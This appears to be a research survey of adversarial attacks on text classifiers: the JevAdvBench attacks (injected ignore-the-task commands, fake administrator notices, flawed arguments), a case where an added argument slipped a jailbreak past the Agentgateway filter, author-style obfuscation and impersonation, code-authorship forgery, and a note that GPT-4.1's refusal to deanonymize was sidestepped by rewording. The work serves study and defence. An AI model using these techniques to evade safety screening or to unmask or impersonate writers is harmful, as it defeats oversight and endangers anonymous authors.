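*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Jev, a language model from TypeSafe that makes decisions about a text. Jev returns a probability of "yes", one of several listed options, or a level on a scale, but no free text. An attacker therefore sees probabilities that a chatbot might not reveal.

To measure the noise floor, unchanged questions were sent to Jev 1.13.0 again, and four of 2,388 calls (0.17%) returned a wrong answer. An attack counted as a success only if Jev had answered the original question correctly and then got the altered version wrong in at least two of three calls. In the invented spam example, an edit with no effect would pass that test 0.7% of the time. Noise may be higher for altered questions, because the search leaves them closer to the point where the answer flips, but the measured floor is far below the success rate of even the weakest attack.

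Language models also reviewed the altered questions and removed those whose correct answer seemed to have changed. The results were:

| Edit | Success rate before review | Success rate after review | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the answer options | 2.4% | 2.4% | 24 |
| Paraphrase one passage | 10.4% | 8.0% | 18 |
| Add options close to the correct one | 38.4% | 8.3% | 8 |
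| Replace words with synonyms | 27.5% | 9.1% | 109 |
| Add a command to one option's description | 21.8% | 21.1% | 20 |
| Change characters | 41.2% | 24.1% | 578 |
| Add someone's opinion | 63.5% | 57.5% | 24 |
| Add irrelevant background | 75.9% | 67.4% | 24 |
| Reorder the evidence | 72.0% | 72.0% | 107 |
| Add a flawed argument | 79.6% | 77.2% | 24 |
| Add a fake administrator's notice | 86.1% | 86.1% | 24 |
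| Add a command to ignore the task | 93.1% | 92.0% | 24 |

Hu and colleagues' conclusion that small edits have little effect on the model's answers holds for synonyms, paraphrases and the order of the options, but not for character changes, which flipped almost a quarter of the answers when the search was long enough. Reordering the evidence flipped far more, although that estimate comes from only 25 questions and has a 95% interval of 33% to 100%.

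Adding text was much more effective than rewording. In one example, a customer asked, "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" Jev had to choose what a direct answer must contain, and correctly chose "limit". It gave the same answer with full confidence when the text began "In what manner many disposable virtual cards". It switched to "balance" when the attacker added an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance. The argument contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

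The same kind of argument worked on Agentgateway, an open-source tool that can use Jev to screen requests to a language model. The argument lowered a jailbreak prompt's risk score from 2.5 to below 1.9, and the tool blocked only prompts that scored 2 or more.

The benchmark's exact percentages are uncertain for two reasons. For 586 of the 862 questions, the answer counted as correct is Jev's own stable answer, although three language-model agents labelled the questions independently and agreed with nearly all of these answers. The review of altered questions is less reliable. On a sample of 52, its different stages matched another language model's labels only 65% to 75% of the time.

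*JevOut* (2026) also found that added context flipped 61.4% of 508 correct decisions by Jev. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that common injected commands changed no correct decisions, which seems to contradict the 92.0% above. The amount of searching may explain much of the difference. In a sample from *JevAdvBench*, injected commands succeeded on the first attempt only about a quarter of the time, and the higher rate came from trying many versions. When *FlipJev* used a search, it found short endings that each flipped 43% of new inputs from the same dataset.

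### Comparing models under the same attacks

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) compares BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5, which have between 110 and 250 million parameters. TextFooler succeeded on 45 of the 48 texts that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler never fooled Flan-T5, and BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa, so Gidatkar and colleagues describe Flan-T5 and RoBERTa as remarkably resilient.

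The evidence is too thin to compare the models' robustness. All seven attempts against RoBERTa failed, but that would not be surprising even if the attack's true success rate were 30%. BERT classified only 48% of the unaltered texts correctly on a two-label task, which is no better than guessing. The models also faced different attacks and some different tasks.

An attacker can also look for edits that lower one model's accuracy but not that of others, which could change their order on a public leaderboard. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried this on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used BAE, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters, with the added constraint that an edited question counted only if the target model got it wrong and the other models still got it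 right. The search used each model's probabilities for the four answers.

With BAE and this constraint, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. The attack reversed the ranking of two Qwen2 models, as Qwen2-7B fell from 74% to 58% and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. The paper's largest drops, of 29 points or more, come only from college chemistry questions, so they aren't comparable with the starting scores.

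The study does not report having people check whether the replacements preserved meaning, and readers in earlier tests rejected nearly all of BAE's replacements. The constraint offers some protection, because a question that the other models still answer correctly probably has the same answer as before. But the search also selects questions on which the other models happen to do well, which is enough to explain small gains such as Llama's two points.

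The models in these two comparisons are small, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores, like the results for GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and Jev 1.13.0, do not show how later models would perform.

### Robustness or a shift of weakness?

Synonym swaps flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct answers, whereas TextFooler fooled BERT on 86.6% of short movie reviews. Much of that gap may come from how strictly each test limited changes in meaning. TFAdjusted, which set strict limits, had a 10.6% success rate against BERT. LBA, which set no minimum similarity, fooled GPT-4o-mini on 71.7% of short movie reviews. The tasks differ, but these figures give little reason to think that newer models resist valid synonym swaps much better than BERT did.

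There is better evidence that the ability to follow instructions makes models more vulnerable to injected commands. Hu and colleagues tested the edits they had found for Jev on eight open models. Two of these compare vectors for the text and the options and don't follow instructions. Injected commands flipped 44.0% and 48.9% of their correct answers, compared with 59% to 84% for the other six. However, these two models did worst when the attacker added options that were nearly correct.

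A flawed argument, however, flipped more than half of the correct answers even on those two models. Researchers had misled reading-comprehension systems with added sentences as early as 2017, so this weakness is older than prompted classifiers. Tests based on word substitution could not detect it. An added argument, at 30 to 180 words, is a much larger edit than a synonym and should have a higher success rate.

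None of these studies compared how well older and newer classifiers resist added text, so they don't establish that the weakness has shifted. They do show that a model's resistance to one kind of edit is a poor guide to its resistance to another. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, across 30 model configurations, resistance to small changes in a text did not necessarily come with resistance to injected commands.

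## Hiding or imitating a writer's style

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of style, such as sentence length or how often they write "although". A stylometric classifier uses these habits to name the author of a text. A writer can change a text so that the classifier no longer names them (dodging) or so that it names a chosen other person (impersonation). Papers on prose usually call these obfuscation and imitation. The writer can change a text much more freely than a word-substitution attack does, because rewording a text doesn't change who wrote it.

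### How software recognises a writer

A famous early case is the Federalist Papers, 85 anonymous essays from the late 18th century that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians disputed who wrote 12 of them. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) report in *Adversarial Stylometry* that most stylometric studies credit James Madison with those 12.

The software first turns each text into a row of numbers, called features. One widely used set, Writeprints-Static, has 557 features, of which 403 are the frequencies of function words such as "the", "of" and "or". These words carry little meaning of their own and occur in texts on any subject. The other features include the frequencies of letters, punctuation marks, parts of speech and common sequences of two or three characters. A classifier then learns which combinations of values are typical of each author.

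Newer systems learn their own features. LUAR, for example, is a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same person and dissimilar vectors to texts by different people. These vectors can also reflect topic, so a system may recognise a writer by their subject instead of their style. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, reduce this risk for their simpler methods by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, which hides the topic but keeps the grammar. "The old dog barked at us" becomes something like "The ADJ NOUN VERB at us".

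Attribution means choosing the most likely author from a list of candidates. A plain attribution classifier always names someone, even if the real author isn't on the list. Verification means deciding whether the author of some known texts also wrote a disputed one, and the answer can be no. Forensic linguists can express the result as a likelihood ratio,

LR = p(s | same author) / p(s | different authors),

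where s is the similarity score that the software gives the texts. A ratio of 100 means that such a score is 100 times more probable if one person wrote everything. It doesn't mean that the odds are 100 to 1, because those also depend on the other evidence in the case. Zeng and Nini report the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive when the score favours the same author and negative when it favours different ones.

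In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity* (2006), Kacmarcik and Gamon tried to measure how much editing it takes to disguise a text's author. For the Federalist Papers, 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution from Madison to Hamilton. However, Brennan and colleagues point out that Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the numbers representing the essays, not the essays themselves. These were changes in feature space, the set of number vectors that a model computes from texts. A writer works in problem space, the set of actual texts, and has to find sentences that produce the right numbers and still make sense.

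### Untrained writers against three classifiers

Brennan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could do this. They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted 45 of 100 submissions. Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other, they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, after reading 2,500 words of it. The participants were generally not professional writers and knew little about stylometry. The task took about an hour.

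Brennan and colleagues then ran the passages through three classifiers. A support vector machine, which learns boundaries between groups of points, used the 557 features. A neural network used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length and readability. The third classifier compared vocabulary and gave more weight to shared words with many synonyms, on the theory that choosing "verdant" over its alternatives reveals a writer's preference. They trained the classifiers on the earlier writing and tested them on random groups of 5 to 40 candidates, with 1,000 groups of each size.

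On undisguised writing, the weakest classifier, the neural network, was between 25% and 63% accurate, depending on the number of candidates. On the disguised passages, the neural network and the synonym method were about as accurate as random guessing. The support vector machine stayed above chance, although the paper concludes that disguise reduced every method to guessing. When Brennan and colleagues added McCarthy to the candidates, the most easily fooled classifier attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The support vector machine did so about half as often as the others.

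Participants said they had disguised themselves by "dumbing down" their writing, and their words and sentences were indeed shorter than usual in both new passages.

The experiment had no control group, so the change of subject may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. Brennan and colleagues measured normal accuracy on samples of the participants' earlier writing, which often covered the same subjects as the training texts, while the disguised passages were on a new subject. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) separated the effects of subject and style by giving new writers all the neighbourhood topic and randomly assigning 21 to receive no instruction about style, 27 to hide theirs and 17 to imitate McCarthy.

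With ten candidates, standard classifiers identified the author of 40% of the ordinary essays and 20% of those in either kind of disguise, compared with 10% for guessing. Even the 40% is low, since the same type of support vector machine was 83% accurate on the original participants' earlier writing, with all 45 candidates. A change of subject and task therefore probably accounts for much of the fall that Brennan and colleagues observed. The new groups were small, and the two experiments gave conflicting results on whether hiding one's style or imitating McCarthy is the better way to avoid identification.

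### Mutant-X: automatic word replacement

Mutant-X, which Mahmood and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates dodging with a genetic algorithm, the search method that Alzantot and colleagues used against sentiment classifiers. In outline, it works as follows:

1. It makes copies of the text and replaces some words in each.
2. An internal classifier estimates the probability that the true author wrote each copy.
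3. A second measure estimates how much of the original meaning each copy preserves.
4. The algorithm combines the two values into a fitness score, which is highest for a copy with a low attribution probability and well-preserved meaning.
5. It keeps the fittest copies, replaces more words in them and scores them again, until the internal classifier names someone else.

Suppose the classifier gives the true author a probability of 0.80 for the original text. One altered copy lowers this to 0.45, with a meaning score of 0.60, and another lowers it to 0.55, with a meaning score of 0.95. If the fitness score is the meaning score plus one minus the probability, the copies get 1.15 and 1.40. The algorithm ranks the second copy higher, even though the first hides the author better.

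The search stops once the text fools the search's own classifier, but an investigator may use a different one. Replacing single words also leaves sentence length and punctuation largely unchanged. Among later tools, Avengers (2021) is designed to work better against classifiers other than its own, and ALISON (2024) replaces phrases instead of single words.

### Translation and paraphrase

A simpler automatic disguise is to translate a text into another language and back. Brennan and colleagues tried this with Google Translate on texts from an earlier group of 12 writers:

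| Classifier | Original text | Via German | Via Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym method | 84.5% | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| Neural network, nine measures | 65.9% | 58.7% | 44.4% |
| Support vector machine, nine measures | 65.1% | 50.1% | 46.0% |

Translation via Japanese reduced the accuracy of two classifiers by about 20 percentage points and had no effect on the third. It could also ruin the text. A line from *The Road* about the things you put into your head being there forever became "You are dead, that there always is set" after translation through German and Japanese. Simpler sentences kept their meaning but often hardly changed, so translation did little to hide the writer's style.

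Translation software has improved since then. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* used a newer version of Google Translate on the control group's essays and found that translating them into Japanese and back reduced accuracy about as much as imitating McCarthy did. Most sentences kept their meaning, but some did not. One described a woman from a town where the shop was five minutes' walk from her house, and its translation said that she "came from her house 5 minutes from her house". The software also copied the misspelling "optomistic" unchanged, and a habitual misspelling can identify its author.

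Large language models can paraphrase more fluently. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (May 2025), Shokri, Levitan and Levitan tested GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on business reviews, film reviews and blog posts by 25 authors. They trained a separate verifier for each author and asked the models to paraphrase the author's texts to hide who wrote them. They measured the verifiers by F1, which combines the share of the author's texts that a verifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

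The average F1 of BERT-based verifiers fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4 paraphrased the texts and to 0.50 after Llama did. The drop varied widely between authors, so the average may be a poor guide to how well paraphrasing would protect a particular writer. For one film reviewer, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.01 with GPT-4 and 0.02 with Llama. For another, it fell from 1.00 to 0.98 with GPT-4 and 0.76 with Llama. With GPT-4, the score fell by less than 0.20 for 14 of the 25 authors.

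Shokri and colleagues then identified the feature that contributed most to recognising each author and told the model to change it. For a blogger who used few double quotation marks, this meant adding more. A verifier based on Writeprints features scored 0.80 on this blogger's original posts, 0.69 after an ordinary GPT-4 paraphrase and 0.35 after the personalised one. The average effect was much smaller. On film reviews, the average score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with GPT-4 but rose from 0.36 to 0.39 with Llama.

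The study did not measure whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, so Llama may have disguised the authors better by preserving less of what they wrote. The verifiers were also trained only on the authors' original texts. An investigator who suspected a paraphrase could train a verifier on paraphrased samples as well.

### Impersonation by prompt

Zeng and Nini describe several murderers who impersonated their victims by sending messages from the victims' phones or email accounts. After killing his wife, Jamie Starbuck wrote to her family and friends for almost three years, posing as her. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two writers apart because they used semicolons for different grammatical functions.

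In March 2026, Zeng and Nini published a test of whether a language model could do better at imitating a writer's style. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target author's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that style. The targets came from collections of emails, text messages and tweets by 182 authors in all. Some prompts were a single sentence, while others listed features to imitate or had the model write several plans and drafts and vote on the best. Zeng and Nini then used six authorship verification methods to compare the results with the target's real writing.

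Most of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, meaning the methods classified the texts as written by someone else. The elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Only AdHominem, a neural network, often gave inconclusive scores close to zero.

Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's correct rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, but the imitations had more distinct words and less repetition than the target's own writing. LUAR may therefore have been detecting machine-written text as well as comparing styles.

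The 69% rise in the rejection rate also reveals a weakness in the verifier, LUAR. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 59% or less. LUAR therefore initially mismatched at least two-fifths of the emails by different people, treating them as the work of one writer, so its resistance to GPT-4o doesn't make it reliable evidence against a suspect.

The attack was also basic. GPT-4o received no feedback from the verifiers and no additional training on the target's writing, and every imitation in a collection was a rewrite of the same source text. No people judged the results, so the imitations might still have deceived a victim's family.

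### Why dodging is easier than impersonation

Hiding an author's style only requires moving the text away from it, in any direction, while imitating a particular writer requires matching many features of that writer's style at once. Paraphrasing with a language model helps with hiding but hinders imitation. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which paraphrased texts took on the language models' own distinctive style. That style can cover up the author's habits, but it isn't the style of the writer being imitated.

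Results also depend on whether the test is attribution or verification. Suppose an imitation is 5 units from the target's writing, 7 from the impostor's own and 8 from a third candidate's. An attribution classifier picks the target, who is the closest. A verifier that accepts only distances below 3 rejects the target as the author, and would also reject the impostor. This difference helps to explain why the McCarthy imitations, which only had to be closer to his style than to the other candidates' styles, did well in 2012 and GPT-4o's did badly in 2026. McCarthy's style is also unusually distinctive.

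None of these studies compares dodging and impersonation using the same authors, language model and verifiers. The results fit the explanation, but they don't measure how much easier dodging is.

### Fooling one classifier is not anonymity

Brennan and colleagues illustrate the privacy risk with Alice, who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at her company. She hides her internet address, but details in the letter show that its writer works there. Her employer, Bob, collects 6,500 words of reports and emails from each of his 100 employees and runs a stylometric classifier to identify the writer. Journalists and activists who write under a pseudonym face the same risk.

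Even if Alice's disguise fools the classifier she tested it on, Bob can use a different classifier, and the results for translation show how much that choice can matter. He can also combine a weak result with other evidence, such as who knew about the abuses. In the 2022 replication, accuracy after disguise was still 20%, twice the chance level, which may be enough to put Alice on a shortlist. If she uses an online translator, the service may keep a record of her text. The next section describes k-anonymity, a formal standard for hiding among other people.

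Language models can also help people identify anonymous writers. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, February 2026) describes an agent, built with GPT-4.1, that identifies who wrote a news article. The agent calculates features such as average word length and sentence length, adds its own description of the style, and compares the article with profiles of possible authors. GPT-4.1 usually refused explicit requests to "deanonymize" an author but often agreed to compare an article's style with that of known authors.

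The agent was much better at checking a suspect than at finding an unknown author. With 500 articles by one target author for reference, it reached an F1 of 0.827. In an open search, with a database of journalists' earlier work, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time. Without the database, it identified no one. Zhang and Zhang then rewrote the articles, either with a plain paraphrase or with instructions based on the agent's own explanation of what had identified the author:

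| Rewriting | One target author, F1 | Open search, author among first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrase gave little protection to an author already under suspicion. Guided rewriting did much better, but the same agent gave the instructions and judged the result, so another investigator's software might still recognise the author. Meaning was checked with a similarity score between vectors, which is weak evidence that the facts of a news story have survived.

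Combining several disguises does not necessarily hide the author. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) disguised Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* using 15 combinations of translation, paraphrase, imitation of an invented persona and altered characters. The versions with altered characters had invisible characters inside words, look-alikes such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o", and British spellings. The candidates were Hughes and two other writers. The classifier attributed all seven versions without altered characters to Hughes and all eight with them to Timothy May.

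The distances suggest that the altered text didn't resemble May's writing either. With altered characters alone, the manifesto was 2.67 from the nearest text by May, 2.76 from one by John Gilmore and 2.79 from the nearest by Hughes. The translated version was only 0.43 from a text by Hughes. The classifier had to pick an author, and May happened to be slightly closer, but a verifier could have rejected all three. The experiment also used only one text, and the original was among the training samples, which made it harder for the ordinary disguises to work.

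Dilworth acknowledges that the altered characters can be stripped out or replaced by software, may draw attention to the text, and may cause trouble for screen readers. The persona rewrites could introduce factual errors, because their prompt told the model to adopt a random person's tone, cultural references and likely gaps in knowledge. Such errors could harm a whistleblower, whose letter depends on exact facts, more than being recognised would. Even a faithful paraphrase removes the writer's voice, which may help make a personal account convincing.

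Disguise also limits what stylometry can prove in court. If a suspect had a reason to hide their style, a mismatch with their earlier writing does little to clear them. A match can also be wrong, particularly if someone has tried to frame the suspect. Brennan and colleagues advise against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases unless there is almost no chance that the writer altered their style.

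## Hiding or imitating a programmer's style

Code stylometry identifies programmers by their habits, such as how they name variables or which kind of loop they prefer. Investigators can use it to trace who wrote malicious software, and a company can use it to check whether a former employee wrote a disputed program. Programmers have less freedom to disguise their style than prose writers do, because the altered program must still produce the same output for every input. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) built an automatic attack that meets this condition and used it both to hide a programmer's identity (dodging) and to imitate another programmer's style (impersonation).

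### What gives a programmer away

Attribution systems use three kinds of features. Layout features describe indentation, comments and the placement of brackets. Lexical features count tokens, such as the keyword `int` or the variable name `ans`. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, which a compiler builds to represent a program's grammatical structure. One such feature might count how often the number 1 appears directly under a `return` statement in the tree.

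Layout is easy to disguise. A classifier that used only layout features recognised 27.5% of the programmers in the study, but 4.5% after a formatting tool gave every file the same layout. Quiring and colleagues therefore formatted every file before their main tests and did not let the attack change the layout.

The files came from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The researchers collected 1,632 C++ files, averaging 74 lines, from 204 programmers who had all solved the same eight problems. They trained the classifiers on seven problems, tested them on the eighth, and repeated this for each problem. Using the same problems for everyone prevented the classifiers from recognising programmers by subject, which had been a difficulty in the experiments on prose.

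Quiring and colleagues rebuilt two published attribution systems. The first, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees and uses lexical and syntactic features. The second, a recurrent network (an LSTM), uses only lexical features. The random forest identified the right author 90.4% of the time and the LSTM 88.4%, compared with about 0.5% for guessing.

In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018) ran two studies with C and C++ programmers and found that a non-expert could fool a random-forest authorship classifier by hand. Quiring and colleagues report that their automatic forgeries succeeded more often than these handmade ones, although the figures come from separate experiments.

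### Small edits, large movements

As with prose, the attacker edits the source code but the classifier works on features computed from it, and it is hard to predict how an edit will change those features. Moving a variable's declaration down a few lines changes several lexical and syntactic features at once. Rescaling the features can spread the effect further. For instance, if each feature records a token's share of the file, adding ten tokens lowers the share of all the others. When the attack disguised a file from the random forest, it usually changed about half of the features, even though most disguises added, removed or changed fewer than five lines.

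An attacker might calculate a feature vector that would fool the classifier, but there is no general procedure for turning that vector into a program. Such a program may not exist, because the vector can describe a syntax tree that C++ does not allow. The attack therefore only changes one complete program into another, using the classifier's scores to choose the changes. It needs access to these scores but no knowledge of the features or the learning method.

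Quiring and colleagues wrote 36 edits for this purpose, using Clang, a compiler tool that can parse a C++ program, change its tree and write it out as code again. The edits belong to five families:

| Family | Number of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop |
| Declaration | 14 | Change a variable's type from `int` to the larger `long` |
| API (ready-made functions) | 9 | Print with `printf` from C instead of `cout` from C++ |
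| Template | 4 | Rename a variable to a name the target often uses |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove the braces around a single statement |

If the attacker has two sample files by the target, the template edits copy names and type definitions from them. Otherwise the attack tries common choices, such as `i`, `j` and `k` for loop counters. The researchers left out obfuscation tools, which scramble code to make it hard to read. The result is conspicuous and doesn't resemble any particular programmer's work.

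### Searching several edits ahead

The simplest way to choose edits is hill climbing, which tries each available edit, keeps the one that improves the score most, and repeats. It fails when several edits would improve the score together but none changes it alone. This can easily happen with a random forest, because each tree compares features with fixed thresholds and its vote stays the same until a feature crosses one.

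Suppose the classifier gives the target author a score of 0.05. Introducing a new type name or changing a loop alone leaves the score at 0.05, but making both edits raises it to 0.30. Hill climbing tests each edit separately, so it finds no improvement and stops.

Monte-Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo, tests whole sequences before it commits to an edit. The root of the search tree is the current program. Each branch is an edit, and the node at its end is the program after that edit. The search repeats four steps:

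1. **Selection:** It follows branches down from the root to a node that it has not yet evaluated. To choose a branch, it alternates between three rules: the highest average score, the fewest visits and the widest spread of scores. This lets it pursue promising edits without neglecting the rest.
2. **Simulation:** It generates random sequences of up to five edits from that node and asks the victim model to score the program at the end of each sequence.
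3. **Expansion:** It adds the edits in these sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same edit share a node.
4. **Backpropagation:** It passes each score back up to the root, and every node along the way records the visit and the score.

After a set number of rounds, the attack permanently applies whichever edit directly below the root has the highest average score. The resulting program becomes the new root, and the search starts again. The attack ends when the classifier gives the wanted answer, the attack reaches a fixed limit, or several rounds bring no improvement. In the invented example, a sequence with both edits scores 0.30, and backpropagation also credits this score to the new type name, even though that edit alone had no effect.

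### A forgery in four edits

In the paper's own example, the attack makes a program by a contestant labelled I look like the work of another, labelled P. The attacker has not seen P's solution to the same problem. The four edits are:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define a new name for a type | `double k, s;` | `td_d k, s;` |
| 2. Change the outer loop | `for (long long ccr = 1; ccr <= t; ++ccr)` | `while (ccr <= t)` |
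| 3. Declare the inner loop's counter earlier | `for (double i = 0; i < n; ++i)` | `for (i = 0; i < n; ++i)` |
| 4. Print with a C function | `cout` | `printf` |

The first edit defines `td_d` as another name for `double` and uses it throughout the program. The second moves the initialization of `ccr` above the loop and `++ccr` to the end of the loop body. The third imitates a habit associated with `while` loops, which have no place to declare a counter. The fourth requires the attack to determine how many decimal places the original program prints, so that `printf` produces the same output.

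These edits match P's preference for `while` loops, C output functions and certain type names. After the fourth edit, the classifier attributes the program to P. The forgery still differs from P's own solution to this problem, which counts down with `while (T--)`, also uses `while` for the inner loop and prints ten decimal places instead of seven. A person comparing the two files might notice these differences, but the attack succeeds as long as the classifier gives P a higher score than the other candidates.

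### How often the attack worked

For dodging, Quiring and colleagues attacked the files that each classifier had attributed correctly. For impersonation, they picked 20 programmers at random and tried to make each one look like each of the others, on all eight problems. That gave 380 pairs and 3,040 attempts per classifier. The success rates were:

| Attack | Random forest | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
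| Dodging | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Impersonation with two sample files | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Impersonation without sample files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The sample files mattered more against the recurrent network, which relies on variable names and included libraries that are hard to guess. Against the random forest, dodging often took only a few changes, such as adding lines that load libraries. Impersonation needed more editing, but most forgeries changed ten lines or fewer. Programmers I and P were the hardest to imitate against the random forest, but 68% of the programmers could pass as I on at least one problem, and 79% could pass as P.

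Quiring and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot query the victim model. They trained the victim and a substitute model on separate files, three per programmer, and built the forgeries against the substitute. Of the forgeries that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the victim, a random forest. The overall success rate was 52%. Liu, Ji and colleagues later built SCAD, a dodging attack that uses a substitute model and so needs neither the victim's scores nor its internal details.

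To check whether the altered code looked plausible, Quiring and colleagues showed files to 15 people, ranging from undergraduates to professional computer scientists. Each person saw three original files for reference and then judged six more, knowing that three were modified. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but 90 judgements are too few to tell whether they had a slight ability to spot the changes or none. Some suspected original files because of unused type definitions or inconsistent operators.

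The readers judged only whether a file looked modified. Someone who knew the target's work well might recognise a forgery even if the code looked natural.

### Does the program still do the same thing?

Program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether two given programs behave alike. The attack therefore relies on two partial safeguards.

The first is equivalence by construction, which means designing each edit to preserve behaviour wherever the attack applies it. Even simple edits require care. In C++, `continue` skips the rest of the current pass through a loop. A `for` loop still increases its counter after `continue`, but if the loop is carelessly converted to a `while` loop with `++ccr` at the end, `continue` also skips that increment, and the program might never stop.

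The second safeguard is testing. The contest provides a test file for each problem, and Quiring and colleagues confirmed that every altered program gave the same output as the original on that file. The programs could still behave differently on inputs the file doesn't include.

One of their edits can change a program's behavior even though the program still passes the tests. It replaces a C++ `string`, which grows to fit its contents, with `char s[1000]`, which holds at most 999 characters and an end marker. The two versions behave alike on short inputs, but a longer input can overrun the array and corrupt memory. Contest problems limit the length of inputs, so their tests may never reveal the fault. In software that accepts input from strangers, the same edit could create a security hole. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that this edit is not strictly equivalent and that some of the exchanged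 functions differ in rare cases, such as when memory runs out. Their success rates probably don't depend much on this one edit, since the attack has 35 others, but the programs counted in those rates were only shown to pass the contest's tests and were not proven equivalent to the originals.

Edits written by a language model need testing even more. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* used GPT-4o to produce 114,016 altered versions of solutions from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Only 41.85% of them passed the site's tests. From these, the researchers removed versions in which GPT-4o had failed to make the requested edit or had also made other changes, leaving 35,498.

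### Anonymity needs a crowd

An attack can count as successful dodging and still leave the programmer exposed. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong author a score of 0.31, the true author 0.30 and everyone else less than 0.02. The top name is wrong, but an investigator who looks at the two highest scores has only two suspects, and one of them is the true author.

k-anonymity is a stricter standard. It requires a group of at least k people, including the true author, who are all equally likely to have written the program. With k = 10, the investigator could do no better than pick one of ten people at random. Quiring and colleagues point out that their attack does not guarantee such a group, because it only moves the program towards another author's style. They suggest that future work could use the same kinds of edit to provide real anonymity. As with prose, any such guarantee would have to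 cover more than one classifier.

### Training on disguised programs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, tried to make attribution networks more robust through adversarial training. They listed 23 style attributes of C, C++ and Java programs, including naming conventions, loop types and the use of library functions. They wrote a faster attack that compares the attacker's program with the target's sample files on these attributes and changes those that differ. To dodge attribution, the attack imitates another author, favouring one whose style requires many changes.

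This attack never queries the classifier while it edits. In one test, it averaged 1.5 seconds per program, compared with 2,417 seconds for Quiring and colleagues' tree search.

RoPGen uses the same method to produce training data. It rewrites each program in the styles of other authors but keeps the true author's name as the label, so the network has to find clues that survive the disguise. It also adds programs with smaller style changes. During training, it takes several smaller networks from the full one, each using only the first part of every layer, and adds their losses to the total:

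total loss = loss of the full network + sum of the losses of the smaller networks

The full network learns from the disguised programs, and the smaller networks learn from slightly changed programs. Because the networks share weights, the full network should learn several ways to recognise an author instead of relying on a few clues.

The results for a recurrent-network system of the kind that Quiring and colleagues attacked, on the contest's C++ programs, were:

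| Attack | Success rate, ordinary training | Success rate, RoPGen |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging by changing style attributes | 94.8% | 15.0% |
| Dodging by tree search, up to 3 edits | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Dodging by tree search, up to 5 edits | 90.5% | 66.6% |
| Impersonation by changing style attributes | 43.9% | 3.4% |
| Impersonation by tree search, up to 3 edits | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Impersonation by tree search, up to 5 edits | 38.8% | 37.7% |

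RoPGen worked very well against the attack that had supplied much of its training data. It gave less protection against dodging by tree search and almost none against impersonation by tree search. The average reductions in attack success, 22.8 percentage points for targeted attacks and 41.0 for untargeted ones, combine both methods and so don't show this difference. Limits on the number of edits also made the tree search weaker than in the original study.

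Accuracy on unaltered programs rose from 88.2% to 92.1% for the recurrent network in the table, but fell from 84.8% to 67.6% for PbNN, a network that analyses paths through the syntax tree. Training PbNN also took about 98 minutes instead of one. Like Quiring and colleagues, the RoPGen team could not rigorously prove that all their edits preserve behaviour.

### Asking a language model who wrote the code

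Choi, Tan and colleagues (January 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could recognise programmers without being specially trained to do so, in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*. They gave each model two programs at a time and asked whether the same person had written both. Half of the 200 pairs had the same author, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

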